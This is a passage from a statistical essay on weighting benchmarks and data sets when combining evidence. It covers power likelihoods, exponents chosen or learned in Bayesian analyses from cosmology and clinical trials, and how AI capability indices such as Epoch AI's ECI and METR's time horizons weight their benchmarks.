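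An analyst can also fit the overall level of the weights to the data. Nakano, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Two-component Bayesian modeling in the data analysis of collective Thomson scattering*, combined two spectra of light scattered by a plasma because they needed both to determine the electric charge of its ions. They gave the spectra equal weights and tested weighting by the number of points as an alternative. They multiplied the combined misfit by a constant that sets how sharply the posterior peaks, and chose the value that made the data most probable. Halving both weights would double that constant, so only the ratio of the weights matters. Their spectra contain many points for choosing the constant, whereas three benchmark summaries would determine it very poorly.

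### Exponents capped at 1 in surrogate training

Reiser, Bürkner and Guthke (2026), in *Bayesian surrogate training on multiple data sources*, build the cap into their method. They train a surrogate, a fast approximation to a slow simulation, on both simulation runs and real measurements. The runs are usually plentiful but inherit the simulation's simplifications, and the measurements are scarce. One number, β, sets both exponents. When β is below 0.5, the measurements keep an exponent of 1 and the simulation runs have an exponent of β/(1 − β). When β is above 0.5, the runs keep an exponent of 1 and the measurements have an exponent of (1 − β)/β. At 0.5, both exponents are 1.

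Reiser and colleagues use the real measurements twice, first to train the surrogate and then to estimate the unknown real-world inputs and the noise. To avoid what they call "double dipping", they discard the first step's estimates of those inputs and the noise. They then estimate both again from the original prior, using only the measurements, at full weight.

The method does not tie β to the sizes of the data sets. Reiser and colleagues tried 21 values and compared the predictions with held-back data, so we can check whether equal influence would have been a good choice. For their real case, they trained a surrogate on 1,000 runs of a standard epidemic model and 60 days of Italian COVID-19 figures from early 2020, then predicted the next 14 days. The best β was about 0.45, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.82 on the simulation runs. Equal influence by size would require an exponent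 of 0.06. The harmonic-mean rule would keep that ratio but give the runs 0.11 and the measurements 1.89. At the best setting, then, the runs counted as more than 800 points against 60 for the measurements. This was one epidemic, and the researchers chose the best value using the same 14 days they used to judge it. Still, the modellers chose the number of simulation runs themselves, and weighting by size ought to help in that situation.

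Their artificial examples show how much the best weight depends on the purpose. In one, the researchers had 30 measurements and 100 runs of a simulation that captured a long-term trend but missed a regular oscillation. Ignoring the simulation gave the best predictions within the range of the measurements, while ignoring the measurements when training the surrogate gave the best predictions beyond it. When five-sixths of the test points lay within the range, the average error was lowest at a β of about 0.1, which reduces the 100 runs to the equivalent of 11. The data sets were the same size each time, so no rule based on size alone could have given all three answers.

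Reiser and colleagues also tried 30, 50 and 100 runs while keeping 30 measurements. The value of β with the lowest average error moved only slightly and stayed between 0.2 and 0.6. Equal influence would put β at 0.50, 0.38 and 0.23 respectively. These values all fall within that range, so the experiment is compatible with weighting by size but gives it little support.

A further test compared power-scaling with an explicit model of the simulation's error, a standard approach that Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in 2001. With a well-chosen β, power-scaling reduced the average error by up to 7%, but the explicit error model gave better probability forecasts, whose quality also depends on whether the stated uncertainty is right.

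## How current AI capability indices weight their benchmarks

AI capability indices rarely assign each benchmark a weight directly. The weights usually follow from the curve that links scores to capability and the method used to fit it. The best documented example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Its original method weighted every score equally, regardless of how many questions the benchmark contained. The Bayesian method that replaced it in November 2026 can give some benchmarks more weight than others, but it still does not use question counts.

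### One squared error per score

The original method is the one Ho and colleagues used for their 1,324 scores. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that made the predicted scores fit the observed ones as closely as possible. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which documents separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, gives the full quantity to be minimised:

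Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × [Σ (a² + D²) + Σ C²],

where M is the number of AI systems and B the number of benchmarks. The first sum has one term per score, and the number of questions does not appear in it. The rest is a small penalty that keeps the estimates from running off to extreme values. With 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, the penalty on GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is about as large as the cost of one score being wrong by five percentage points. It has a noticeable effect only on systems with very few informative scores.

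Ho and colleagues wanted to see whether the simplest version would work, because methods for combining unlike benchmarks were largely untested.

Minimising squared errors is equivalent to maximising a Gaussian likelihood in which every score has the same standard deviation, σ. At a score of 50%, sampling error alone is 13 percentage points on a test of 15 questions and 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,000, but the fit treats the two scores as equally reliable. Replacing a score's binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n, with σ² is equivalent to raising its likelihood to the power p(1 − p)/(nσ²). For a given score, this exponent is inversely proportional to the number of questions, like the weights in the xenon study. Least squares on benchmark scores is therefore a form of equal influence, although nobody chose it to offset size.

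### Which benchmarks move the estimate

Equal standing in the sum does not give every benchmark the same pull on a system's estimate. Suppose the difficulties and slopes are known and the penalty is negligible. Write μ for the predicted score and g for its gradient, the rate at which it rises with capability. For the logistic curve, g = aμ(1 − μ). At the best-fitting capability the derivative of the sum of squares is zero, so

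Σ g(s − μ) = 0,

where s is the observed score. If y is the capability that one benchmark implies on its own, the gap s − μ is roughly g(y − C). Substituting this and solving for C gives

C = Σ g²y / Σ g².

Each benchmark's weight is the square of the gradient. With a slope of 1, the weight is 0.0625 at a score of 50%, 0.0256 at 80% and 0.0004 at 98%, so a benchmark at 98% has about 1/160 of the weight of one at 50%. Sampling error would justify a much smaller reduction, to about 1/13.

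A benchmark's weight depends on its slope as well as on the system's score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the published scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 per index point, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Under least squares, ARC-AGI would have about seven times the weight of WeirdML for a system at 145.4. For a system at 160, with predicted scores of 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML, WeirdML would have 2.6 times the weight of ARC-AGI.

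By this formula, a benchmark is most informative when it has a steep curve and a difficulty close to the system's own capability. A benchmark that is far too hard gets as little weight as one that is far too easy. Epoch AI says that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability, but under this formula that is true only for strong systems. Benchmarks that are far too hard are also difficult to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve.

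In the running example, least squares gives a capability of 1.68, compared with 1.5 for the plain average and 1.02 with precision weights. Benchmark A gets about 9% of the weight, down from 96% with precision weights. This is partly because a system with a capability of 1.68 should score 89% on A, where the curve is flatter than at the observed 80%. So the higher the capability implied by the other benchmarks, the less a low score on an easy benchmark counts. The number of questions in A does not affect the estimate.

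The error bars in the original study ignore question counts too. Ho and colleagues changed one estimate at a time and recorded how large a change raised the total squared error by 5%. The resulting bars show how sensitive the fit is to each estimate, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

### The present Epoch index

Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, give better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI systems as the reasons for the change. The logistic curve stays the same. Epoch AI now fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by Bayes' rule, and assumes that scores on benchmark b scatter around the curve with standard deviation

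2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)).

Here σ_b is the noise level of that benchmark, measured at a predicted score of 50%. The analysis estimates it from how closely all systems' scores on that benchmark follow the curve. Scores vary around the curve according to a Beta distribution, which, like the scores, is limited to values between 0 and 1.

This standard deviation has the same form as the binomial one, √(μ(1 − μ)/n), and the two are equal when n = 1/(4σ_b²). The model therefore gives each benchmark an effective sample size that depends on its noise level, not its length. The prior puts a typical noise level at about 0.1, or ten percentage points, at which a benchmark counts as 25 questions. To count as 10,000 questions, it would need a noise level of 0.005, with systems from many developers all scoring within about a percentage point of the curve. A long benchmark can still gain some weight from its length,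 because lower sampling error reduces scatter, but only if other sources of scatter are small.

Epoch AI says it aims to give more weight to the benchmarks with "the most signal". In the new model, a benchmark's weight is approximately a²μ(1 − μ)/(4σ_b²). The weight rises with a steeper slope (a) and lower noise (σ_b), and saturation reduces it less sharply than in the previous model.

A worked example in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that built a simple model on Epoch AI's public code, gives a rough check of the difference. The post assumed constant noise for each benchmark, as least squares does, and divided it by the slope of the curve relating score to capability to get the uncertainty in capability. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, a score of 50% implied an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implied 176 ± 4. If the noise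 shrank towards the ends of the range, as the new model assumes, the ± 4 would be about ± 1.7. The post notes that constant noise fits poorly near 0% and 100%, where real scores vary less.

Perfect scores are a weak point of the new method. The Beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999 before fitting. The results are sensitive to that choice for scores of 100%, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). This is because the Beta likelihood depends on the logarithm of one minus the score, which falls without limit as the score approaches 1. With a slope of 1 and the typical noise level, a perfect score fits best with a capability 3.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty if it is recorded as 0.99, 4.4 units if recorded as 0.999, and 4.9 units if recorded as 0.9999. The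 difference between 3.6 and 4.4 units is most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. A binomial likelihood needs no such adjustment, but it requires the number of questions in the benchmark.

Epoch AI limits the problem by including a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. But once a system qualifies, all its scores count, including those outside that range.

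The published score for each system is the mean of its posterior distribution, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because they define the scale, so every other system's interval is relative to those two. Before the change, Epoch AI listed OpenAI's o1 at 142.67, with an interval from 140.92 to 143.72.

Epoch AI still uses least squares for its single-domain indices. It takes difficulties and slopes from the main index, fits each system's capability to its scores in that domain, and gets the interval by repeatedly resampling the system's benchmark results. Resampling captures disagreement between benchmarks, whatever its cause, but it works badly with few results, and Epoch AI requires only two. With two results, half the resamples contain the same result twice, and the estimated standard error of a plain average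 is about 29% too small.

None of these calculations uses the standard errors of individual scores, even where Epoch AI has them. For example, Epoch AI runs most systems 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and shows a standard error beside the average, but the index uses only the score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reports that Epoch AI uses each system's best score on each benchmark. If those scores come from several settings of the same system, picking the best will on average favour lucky results, especially on short tests, where chance affects scores more.

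### How much of the disagreement is sampling error

Whether it is reasonable to ignore question counts depends on how much of the scatter around the curve comes from the finite number of questions. An independent capability scale gives a way to estimate this. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one to measure how fast the price of AI services has fallen at constant quality. No single benchmark covered every system on sale, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores of 782 systems on 64 benchmarks. The model is

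log-odds of the score = a(C − D) + error,

where the error is Gaussian with the same standard deviation for every benchmark. Zhu estimates it at 0.449. Separate values for each benchmark would have been more flexible, but they collapsed on benchmarks with few scores.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so at a score of 50% its sampling error in log-odds is 0.14. That is about a third of the total standard deviation of 0.449, so it accounts for only a tenth of the total variance. On a 30-question test with the same score, the sampling error would be 0.37 and would account for two-thirds of that variance.

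For benchmarks of a few hundred questions or more, most of the scatter comes from something other than the number of questions. Subtracting the sampling variance for 198 questions from the total leaves about 0.18. If every benchmark had that much additional variance, a score of 50% on 10,000 questions would deserve 1.7 times the weight of the same score on 30 questions. Precision weighting would give it 333 times the weight. Equal influence is much closer to the 1.7 ratio, though it gives the short test somewhat too much weight. The harmonic-mean rule from the xenon study would add to that excess if it raised the exponent of the 30-question test above 1.

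The figure of 0.18 is only a rough guide. Zhu's standard deviation is an average over benchmarks of many lengths, including short ones, so subtracting the sampling variance of one particular benchmark is not exact. Some of what remains is not error in the ordinary sense but comes from differences in how evaluators ran the tests and from AI systems being better at one kind of task than another. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding questions to either benchmark would give a more precise measure of that difference but would not remove it.

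The comparison also fails near the ends of the range. At a score of 98%, the sampling error on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is 0.51 in log-odds, more than the standard deviation of 0.449 that Zhu's model uses for all errors together. Zhu, like Epoch AI, records perfect scores as 0.999, or 6.9 in log-odds. On a 30-question test, 29 correct answers give 3.4, so one more raises the recorded score by 3.5, nearly eight times the model's standard deviation. When Zhu halved the adjustment, the estimated annual fall in log prices barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49. That is reassuring about an average over hundreds of systems, but it is weak evidence about any one system with a perfect score on a short test.

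Zhu also gives some benchmarks more influence than others in a way that the error term does not show. Zhu first sets the scale using ten anchor benchmarks that have enough scores from both before and after July 2024. Zhu then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while fitting the other 54 benchmarks, so that recent tests with few scores cannot distort the comparison between older and newer systems. The newer tests still affect the estimated capability of systems that took them, but they do not change the anchors' difficulties or slopes. Any defect in an anchor affects the rest of the scale.

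### Three fits to the same scores

The three methods differ in how they treat saturated tests. For benchmarks with equal slopes and equal noise levels, the weight of a score is proportional to the square of p(1 − p) in Epoch AI's original method and to p(1 − p) in its current one. On Zhu's log-odds scale, the weight does not depend on the score, because the errors are the same size everywhere. The three methods give the following results for the running example when the difficulties are known.

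| Method | What it treats as equal across benchmarks | Share of A | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated precision | Nothing; error depends on questions and score | 96% | 1.02 |
| Original ECI | Error in percentage points | 9% | 1.68 |
| Present ECI, with equal noise levels | Effective number of questions | 21% | 1.59 |
| Zhu's scale | Error in log-odds | 33% | 1.50 |

All three index methods prevent A from dominating, but their results still differ by up to 0.18. The differences come from technical assumptions about whether scatter is constant in percentage points or in log-odds, not from decisions about how much a benchmark should count, and those assumptions can be checked against data. Scores vary less near 0% and 100%, which is evidence against the original ECI's assumption of constant scatter in percentage points. Extreme scores have large sampling errors in log-odds, which is evidence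 against Zhu's constant error, at least for short tests.

### Time horizons and occupational weights

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, works with individual tasks instead of benchmark scores. It estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to task length. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that this curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, which tend to make it too shallow. A shallower curve raises the time horizon at a 50% success rate and lowers it at 80%. For recent systems, reasonable alternative curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

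Easy tasks had almost no weight in the original ECI because it was fitted by least squares. When an analyst fits a logistic curve to passes and failures by maximum likelihood, each result influences the curve in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the predicted probability of success, p. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99% has about twice the influence of a failure on one with a rate of 50%. Least squares multiplies the gap by p(1 − p), so the failure on the easier task has only about a thirteenth of the influence of the other. Maximum likelihood uses more of the information if the curve is right, but if a few easy tasks have faulty instructions or broken scoring, those faults can distort the whole curve.

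A group's share of the tasks doesn't show how much it influences the estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out makes little difference to most systems' 50% horizons, but it reduces the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR attributes this to the system's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and considers those scores legitimate. A small group of tasks can strongly affect a strong system's estimate if few other tasks are hard enough to test it.

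Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, sets weights by hand for its indices of professional work. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, intended to compare AI systems on the work that matters in each field. Each index weights capabilities by how often they occur in real tasks in that field, using categories of work activity modelled on O*NET, the United States government's database of occupations. A capability that lawyers use often therefore gets a large weight in the law index, even if its benchmark is short or noisy.

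Such weights define what the index measures. Unlike the exponents in a Bayesian calibration, they do not reflect how reliable each score is, so an analyst who adopts them still has to work out the uncertainty separately. If an index gives equal weight to a 30-question benchmark and a 10,000-question benchmark, and a system scores 50% on both, the sampling error of the average is 4.6 percentage points. Almost all of that error comes from the shorter benchmark, so adding questions to the longer one would barely reduce it.

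## Letting the data or a criterion choose the weights

An analyst who wants the weights to reflect each benchmark's reliability can estimate them instead of setting them by hand. Some cosmologists give each data set an unknown exponent and average over its possible values. Statisticians who combine clinical trials with other data often choose the exponent by a criterion, such as how well the combined model predicts the trial's results. Both methods were designed for sources with many data points, whereas a benchmark summary contains a single score.

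### Unknown exponents, averaged out

Cosmologists whose data sets disagreed used to drop some and weight the rest equally, which amounts to allowing only the exponents 0 and 1. Hobson, Bridle and Lahav (2002), in *Combining cosmological datasets*, give each data set an unknown exponent α instead. Before seeing the data they expect the published error bars to be right, so they want a prior with a mean of 1. Of all the distributions with that mean, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond the mean:

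prior(α) = exp(−α).

This is a broad prior. It gives a 37% probability to exponents above 1 and a 10% probability to exponents below 0.1.

Suppose a data set has n points with Gaussian errors. Let χ² be the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the model's predictions, with each gap divided by its error bar. The ordinary likelihood is proportional to exp(−χ²/2). Raising it to the power α has the same effect as multiplying every error bar by 1/√α. A bell curve with longer error bars is lower as well as wider, so the properly normalised likelihood is proportional to

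α^(n/2) exp(−αχ²/2).

Without the factor α^(n/2), lowering α to zero would always improve the fit, and the analysis would ignore the data. Multiplying by the prior and integrating over all values of α gives

∫ α^(n/2) exp(−α(χ²/2 + 1)) dα = Γ(n/2 + 1)/(χ²/2 + 1)^(n/2 + 1).

The gamma function Γ(n/2 + 1) is a constant here because n is fixed. Taking −2 times the logarithm and dropping constants leaves

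(n + 2) ln(χ² + 2).

The ordinary best fit minimises the sum of χ² over the data sets, but with unknown exponents the best fit minimises the sum of this expression. A logarithm grows slowly, so a data set far from the others has only a limited influence on the estimate. The derivative of the new expression is (n + 2)/(χ² + 2) times the derivative of χ², so this ratio acts as the data set's weight. It is close to 1 when χ² is close to n, as it should be if the error bars are right, and falls as the fit gets worse.

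Hobson and colleagues also report an effective weight, the value of α that maximises the normalised likelihood. Setting the derivative of (n/2) ln α − αχ²/2 to zero gives α = n/χ². The two measures nearly agree for large data sets but differ greatly when n is 1.

### Testing whether the weights are needed

Hobson and colleagues decide whether to treat the exponents as unknown by comparing the evidence for that model with the evidence for the ordinary analysis. The evidence is the probability of the observed data, averaged over the prior for all the unknowns. A model with extra unknowns spreads its probability over more possible data sets, so its evidence is not automatically higher. A ratio of the first model's evidence to the second's well above 1 favours unknown exponents, and a ratio well below 1 favours the ordinary analysis.

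They tested this on simulated data by trying to recover a straight line with slope 1 and intercept 1 from two sets of five points, each with noise of 0.1. When the two sets conflicted, the posterior had two peaks, each with its own weights.

| Fault in the first set | Evidence ratio | Effective weights at the higher peak (first set, second set) | At the lower peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.79, 2.64 | – |
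| Error bars five times too small | 21,000 | 0.12, 1.28 | – |
| Points drawn from a line with slope 0 and intercept 1.5 | 11.6 | 3.11, 0.18 | 0.11, 6.41 |
| Points drawn from a line with slope 0.7 and intercept 0.7 | 5,900 | 0.066, 7.96 | 3.31, 0.079 |

When the error bars were wrong, the ordinary analysis excluded the true line with far more than 99% confidence, while the new posterior included it comfortably within the 95% region. But the method only partly corrected the first set's error bar. The right exponent was 1/25, or 0.04, and the effective weight was 0.12, which implies an error bar of 0.058 instead of the true 0.1. Five points are too few to measure noise well, which is also why the faultless sets received weights of 1.79 and 2.64.

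A systematic error is harder to deal with. In both examples, an analyst could detect the conflict from the evidence ratio but could not tell which set was at fault. In the third row of the table, the higher peak lay near the wrong line, so an analyst who reported only the best fit would have trusted the faulty data and discounted the good data.

Hobson and colleagues then applied the method to four sets of measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The evidence ratio was 0.05, or 0.08 after allowing for uncertain instrument calibration, so the weights were unnecessary. The data sets agreed with one another, and averaging over the exponents made almost no difference to the results. For example, the 68% interval for the density of ordinary matter was 0.019 to 0.023 with and without the weights.

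### Why an exponent is allowed when the model is wrong

In the example with the wrong error bars, α has a true value. No exponent is correct in that sense when the data come from the wrong line. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a justification for exponents that does not need a true value. They start from a loss l(θ, x), a number that measures how badly the parameter value θ fits the data x. They then look for the probability distribution over θ that minimises

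average loss + divergence from the prior.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards fit to the data and the second discourages moving far from the prior. The minimum is at

posterior(θ) ∝ exp(−l(θ, x)) × prior(θ).

Bissiri and colleagues prove that the divergence must take this form for the update to be coherent, meaning that the posterior is the same whether the data arrive together or one after the other. The formula becomes Bayes' rule when the loss is minus the log-likelihood, which is the right loss if the model is true. If the model is wrong, it is also legitimate to multiply that loss by w, which gives a power likelihood with exponent w.

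The argument allows an exponent but does not determine its value. Overstall and McGree (2022), in *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models*, use the framework to calibrate physical models and call the scale of the resulting posterior "essentially arbitrary" until the analyst adds a rule for setting it.

Coherence is also a reason not to weight by size. An analyst can update on one data set at a time only if the loss for each does not depend on which others will follow. Under the harmonic-mean rule from the xenon study, a sixth experiment would change the exponents of the first five, so an analyst who had already combined those five would have to start again.

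### Criteria for choosing an exponent

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) reviews the main criteria. Under the coverage criterion, the analyst adjusts the exponent until 95% intervals contain the target value in about 95% of repeated samples. Under information matching, the analyst sets the exponent so that the posterior's width matches the actual sampling variability of the estimate. For a single unknown quantity, this exponent is the variance the model assumes divided by the true variance. The exponent of 0.11 for DROP, which corrected for questions about the same passage, is an example. A third criterion is the predictive score, the average log-probability that the fitted model assigns to unseen data.

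Coverage and information matching correct the width of a posterior that is centred in the right place. Lin and colleagues point out that these methods do not suit a source whose bias persists however much data it supplies. They face this problem when adding a large set of health records to a small randomised trial, because hidden differences between treated and untreated patients may bias the records. They therefore keep the trial's exponent at 1, try exponents between 0 and 1 for the records, and choose the one with the best predictive score on the trial's patients.

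They tested the method on simulated data, with 500 patients in the trial and 1,000 in the records. A hidden factor made patients in the records more likely to receive the treatment and more likely to have a high outcome. The table shows results for the average effect of the treatment, averaged over 500 simulations. Power is the share of simulations that detected the effect.

| Strength of hidden factor | Exponent | Coverage of 95% intervals | Power | Reduction in mean squared error |
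|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 95% | 85% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 94% | 91% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 92% | 83% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 93% | 72% | 1% |
| Trial alone | – | 94% | 57% | – |

The exponent fell as the bias grew, and coverage never dropped below 91% at any strength tested. Accuracy improved greatly when the records were nearly unbiased but hardly at all when they were badly biased. The power figures are less impressive than they look, because power was higher with a moderate bias than with none, even though the records had a lower exponent. The hidden factor probably pushed the estimated effect upward, which made it easier to detect.

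Lin and colleagues also prove that the chosen exponent tends to zero as the data grow if the bias does not shrink. This approach requires one source that the analyst can trust. The analyst can trust the trial because it is randomised, but there is no comparable reason to think that any benchmark measures general capability without bias.

### Whether prediction can identify an exponent

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, question whether a predictive score can be used to choose an exponent at all. They prove that in large samples all exponents within a fixed positive range give almost equally good predictions, whether or not the model is correct. In simulations with a simple Gaussian model, they varied the exponent from 0.01 to 100, and predictions hardly changed over most of that range once the sample reached a moderate size.

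The reason is easy to see in that model. If n observations have variance σ² and the exponent is w, the prediction for one new observation has variance

σ²(1 + 1/(wn)).

With 100 observations, the predictive variance is 1.02σ² for an exponent of 0.5 and 1.005σ² for an exponent of 2. Nearly all of it comes from the new observation, so the two exponents' scores are too close to choose between them. The exponent can matter in small samples, but there it is unreliable to use cross-validation, which scores predictions for observations left out of the fit. McLatchie and colleagues found that cross-validation mostly selected an exponent of either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which ignores the uncertainty.

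The results of McLatchie and colleagues are consistent with those of Lin and colleagues. McLatchie and colleagues study one data set with one exponent, which changes the width of the posterior but hardly moves its centre in large samples. When two sources disagree, the ratio of their exponents does move the centre, and a wrong centre leads to bad predictions. A predictive score can therefore help to choose the ratios between exponents even when it is little help in choosing their overall level.

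Lee and colleagues show that the level can be learned too, by holding back a set of calibration data and scoring the joint probability of the whole set instead of one observation at a time. The difference is clearest for the average of 100 new observations in the example above. Its predictive variance is 0.03σ² with an exponent of 0.5 and 0.015σ² with an exponent of 2, a factor of two, while the variances for a single new observation differ by only 1.5%. For AI systems, this suggests testing an exponent on the overall score of a benchmark left out of the fit, not on individual questions.

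Lee and colleagues also argue that an analyst cannot in general learn the exponent by giving it a prior and estimating it from the same data as the other unknowns. Hobson and colleagues use this method, which is easiest to defend when the only fault is a misstated error bar, because the exponent is then an ordinary unknown in a correct model.

### Exponents with a prior in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have much experience with putting a prior on an exponent, because the power prior of Ibrahim and Chen can be used in this way. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a review of papers indexed up to June 2025, identifies 218 methods for borrowing data from one group of patients to study another. It discusses power priors at length.

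*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains a flaw in the original version. When the exponent was unknown, multiplying the likelihood by a constant changed the result, although it should make no difference. For example, the probability of exactly 10 correct answers out of 20 includes a factor of 184,756, the number of ways to arrange them, whereas the probability of one particular sequence of answers does not. Both probabilities describe the same performance, but raising them to an unknown exponent w turns the factor into 184,756^w, which favours large exponents. The normalised power prior removes this effect by dividing by a normalising constant that depends on w.

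In the normalised version, agreement between data sets changes the distribution of the exponent only slightly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where each data set is a single estimate with a standard error, like a benchmark summary. If the prior for the exponent is a Beta distribution with parameters p and q, perfect agreement between an old and a new study can at best change it to roughly a Beta distribution with parameters p + ½ and q, even if both studies are infinitely large. Starting from a uniform prior, the average exponent rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. In a real example, two drug trials gave estimates of 0.15 and 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.06, and the distribution of the exponent hardly changed.

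Disagreement between the two studies is only slightly more informative about the exponent than agreement. When the new study is perfectly precise and the old one is three standard errors away, the most probable exponent is about 0.1, with a wide spread around it. Pawel and colleagues suggest that this is because information about the exponent depends on the number of data sets, not the number of patients, and two data sets give only one comparison.

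With enough data, however, the method discards an old study that is wrong by even a negligible amount. *ANPP* (2024) describes a proof that the exponent converges to zero as both data sets grow if there is any discrepancy between them. This happens because a fixed difference equals more standard errors as the data grow. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites earlier simulations in which large data sets were discounted more than the analysts wanted.

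Wang and colleagues consider power priors flexible and easy to interpret, but they warn about both fixed and adaptive versions. With a fixed exponent, a source's influence still grows with its size, so a large source can dominate even when it conflicts with the target data. An adaptive exponent reduces borrowing when the sources conflict, but unusual target data can lead to the wrong amount of borrowing. The result can also depend on the prior chosen for the exponent, which analysts often find hard to justify.

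### One score per benchmark

Benchmark summaries are a hard case for all these methods. When a benchmark has a single score, n is 1 and its χ² is the squared distance between its estimate and the combined one, measured in its own standard errors. A single score has no scatter from which to judge its error bar, so these methods can infer the benchmark's weight only from its disagreement with other benchmarks.

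For the running example, the method of Hobson and colleagues minimises

3 ln(1,600(C − 1.0)² + 2) + 3 ln(50(C − 1.6)² + 2) + 3 ln(12.5(C − 1.9)² + 2).

The expression is lowest at a capability of 1.00, where it is about 18.5. It dips again at 1.58, to about 24.5. The weights are very different at the two points.

| | Best fit | Second dip |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Weight of A, (n + 2)/(χ² + 2) | 1.49 | 0.006 |
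| Weight of B | 0.15 | 1.49 |
| Weight of C | 0.25 | 0.91 |

The best fit therefore gives A a high weight and gives low weights to the two benchmarks that roughly agree with each other, because A has the smallest standard error. The gap between A's and B's estimates is 4.2 of B's standard errors but 24 of A's, so giving B a low weight incurs a smaller penalty than doing the same to A. If A had the same score on about 1,250 questions instead of 10,000, the two dips would be equally deep. The learned weights still depend on size, although they were introduced to reduce that dependence.

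The full posterior leaves more uncertainty than the best fit suggests, with about a fifth of the probability above 1.3. Its peak at 1.00 is about 20 times as high as the one at 1.58 but much narrower. The evidence ratio of about 1,700 strongly favours treating the exponents as unknown. So even three summaries can show that something is wrong with the stated errors, but not which benchmark's error is misstated.

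The second peak depends on the prior for the exponents. For a single score, averaging over α turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. A gamma prior with the same mean of 1, but a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1, gives ten degrees of freedom. The second peak then disappears, and the only peak is at 1.01. Three scores provide very little information for choosing between these priors.

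Treating each question as a data point would not help, because scatter between questions does not measure an error that all of A's questions share. If individual answers scatter as much as the model predicts, A's χ² is close to 10,000 and its weight is close to 1, wherever the combined estimate falls among the three benchmarks. The weights of B and C are then about 0.92 and 0.84, and the estimate is 1.02, the same as with no exponents.

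A power prior requires the analyst to say which source to trust. Leaving C aside, suppose B is the trusted benchmark and A has an unknown exponent with a uniform prior. The median of A's exponent is then about 0.01, which gives a combined estimate of about 1.5. If A is the trusted benchmark instead, B's exponent has a median of about 0.13 and the estimate is 1.0. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of trusted source.

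Predictive scores work somewhat better for setting the overall level of the exponents. An analyst could give all three benchmarks the same exponent and choose the value that best predicts each benchmark's capability estimate from the other two. That value is about 0.002. It widens the standard deviation from 0.025 to about 0.5, which is much more realistic given how far apart the estimates are, but leaves the combined estimate at 1.02. To change the combined estimate, the analyst would also have to choose the ratios between the exponents, with only three held-out scores to judge them by.

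Results for many AI systems on the same benchmarks provide more information, because each benchmark's noise shows in the scatter of scores around its curve. But this fails for benchmarks that few systems have taken. Zhu could not use a separate error variance for each benchmark for this reason, as the one with the fewest results had only five. With so few points, the benchmark's difficulty and slope, together with the systems' capabilities, can adjust until the curve passes almost exactly through them. The estimated variance then shrinks towards zero, the likelihood grows without limit, and the benchmark with the least data appears to be the most reliable. A shared variance avoids this problem, but the model then can't estimate how reliable each benchmark is.

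An earlier version of the cosmologists' method would fail in the same way in the running example. That version used a prior proportional to 1/α and minimised the sum of n ln χ². With one score per benchmark, χ² is zero at each benchmark's own estimate, so the sum falls to minus infinity at all three estimates. The exponential prior prevents this by adding the 2 in ln(χ² + 2). The prior on noise levels in Epoch AI's current index gives similar protection when there are few results.

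## Modelling the errors instead of weighting the data

Supporters of modelled errors include in their model the disagreement between benchmarks that chance does not explain, and derive the weights from Bayes' rule. For a single AI system, this still gives a power likelihood, but its exponents come from a quantity that an analyst can estimate and check.

### A variance for disagreement

The usual tool is the random-effects model, which meta-analysts use when studies of one treatment differ by more than chance. For benchmark i, it splits the error in the capability estimate into two parts:

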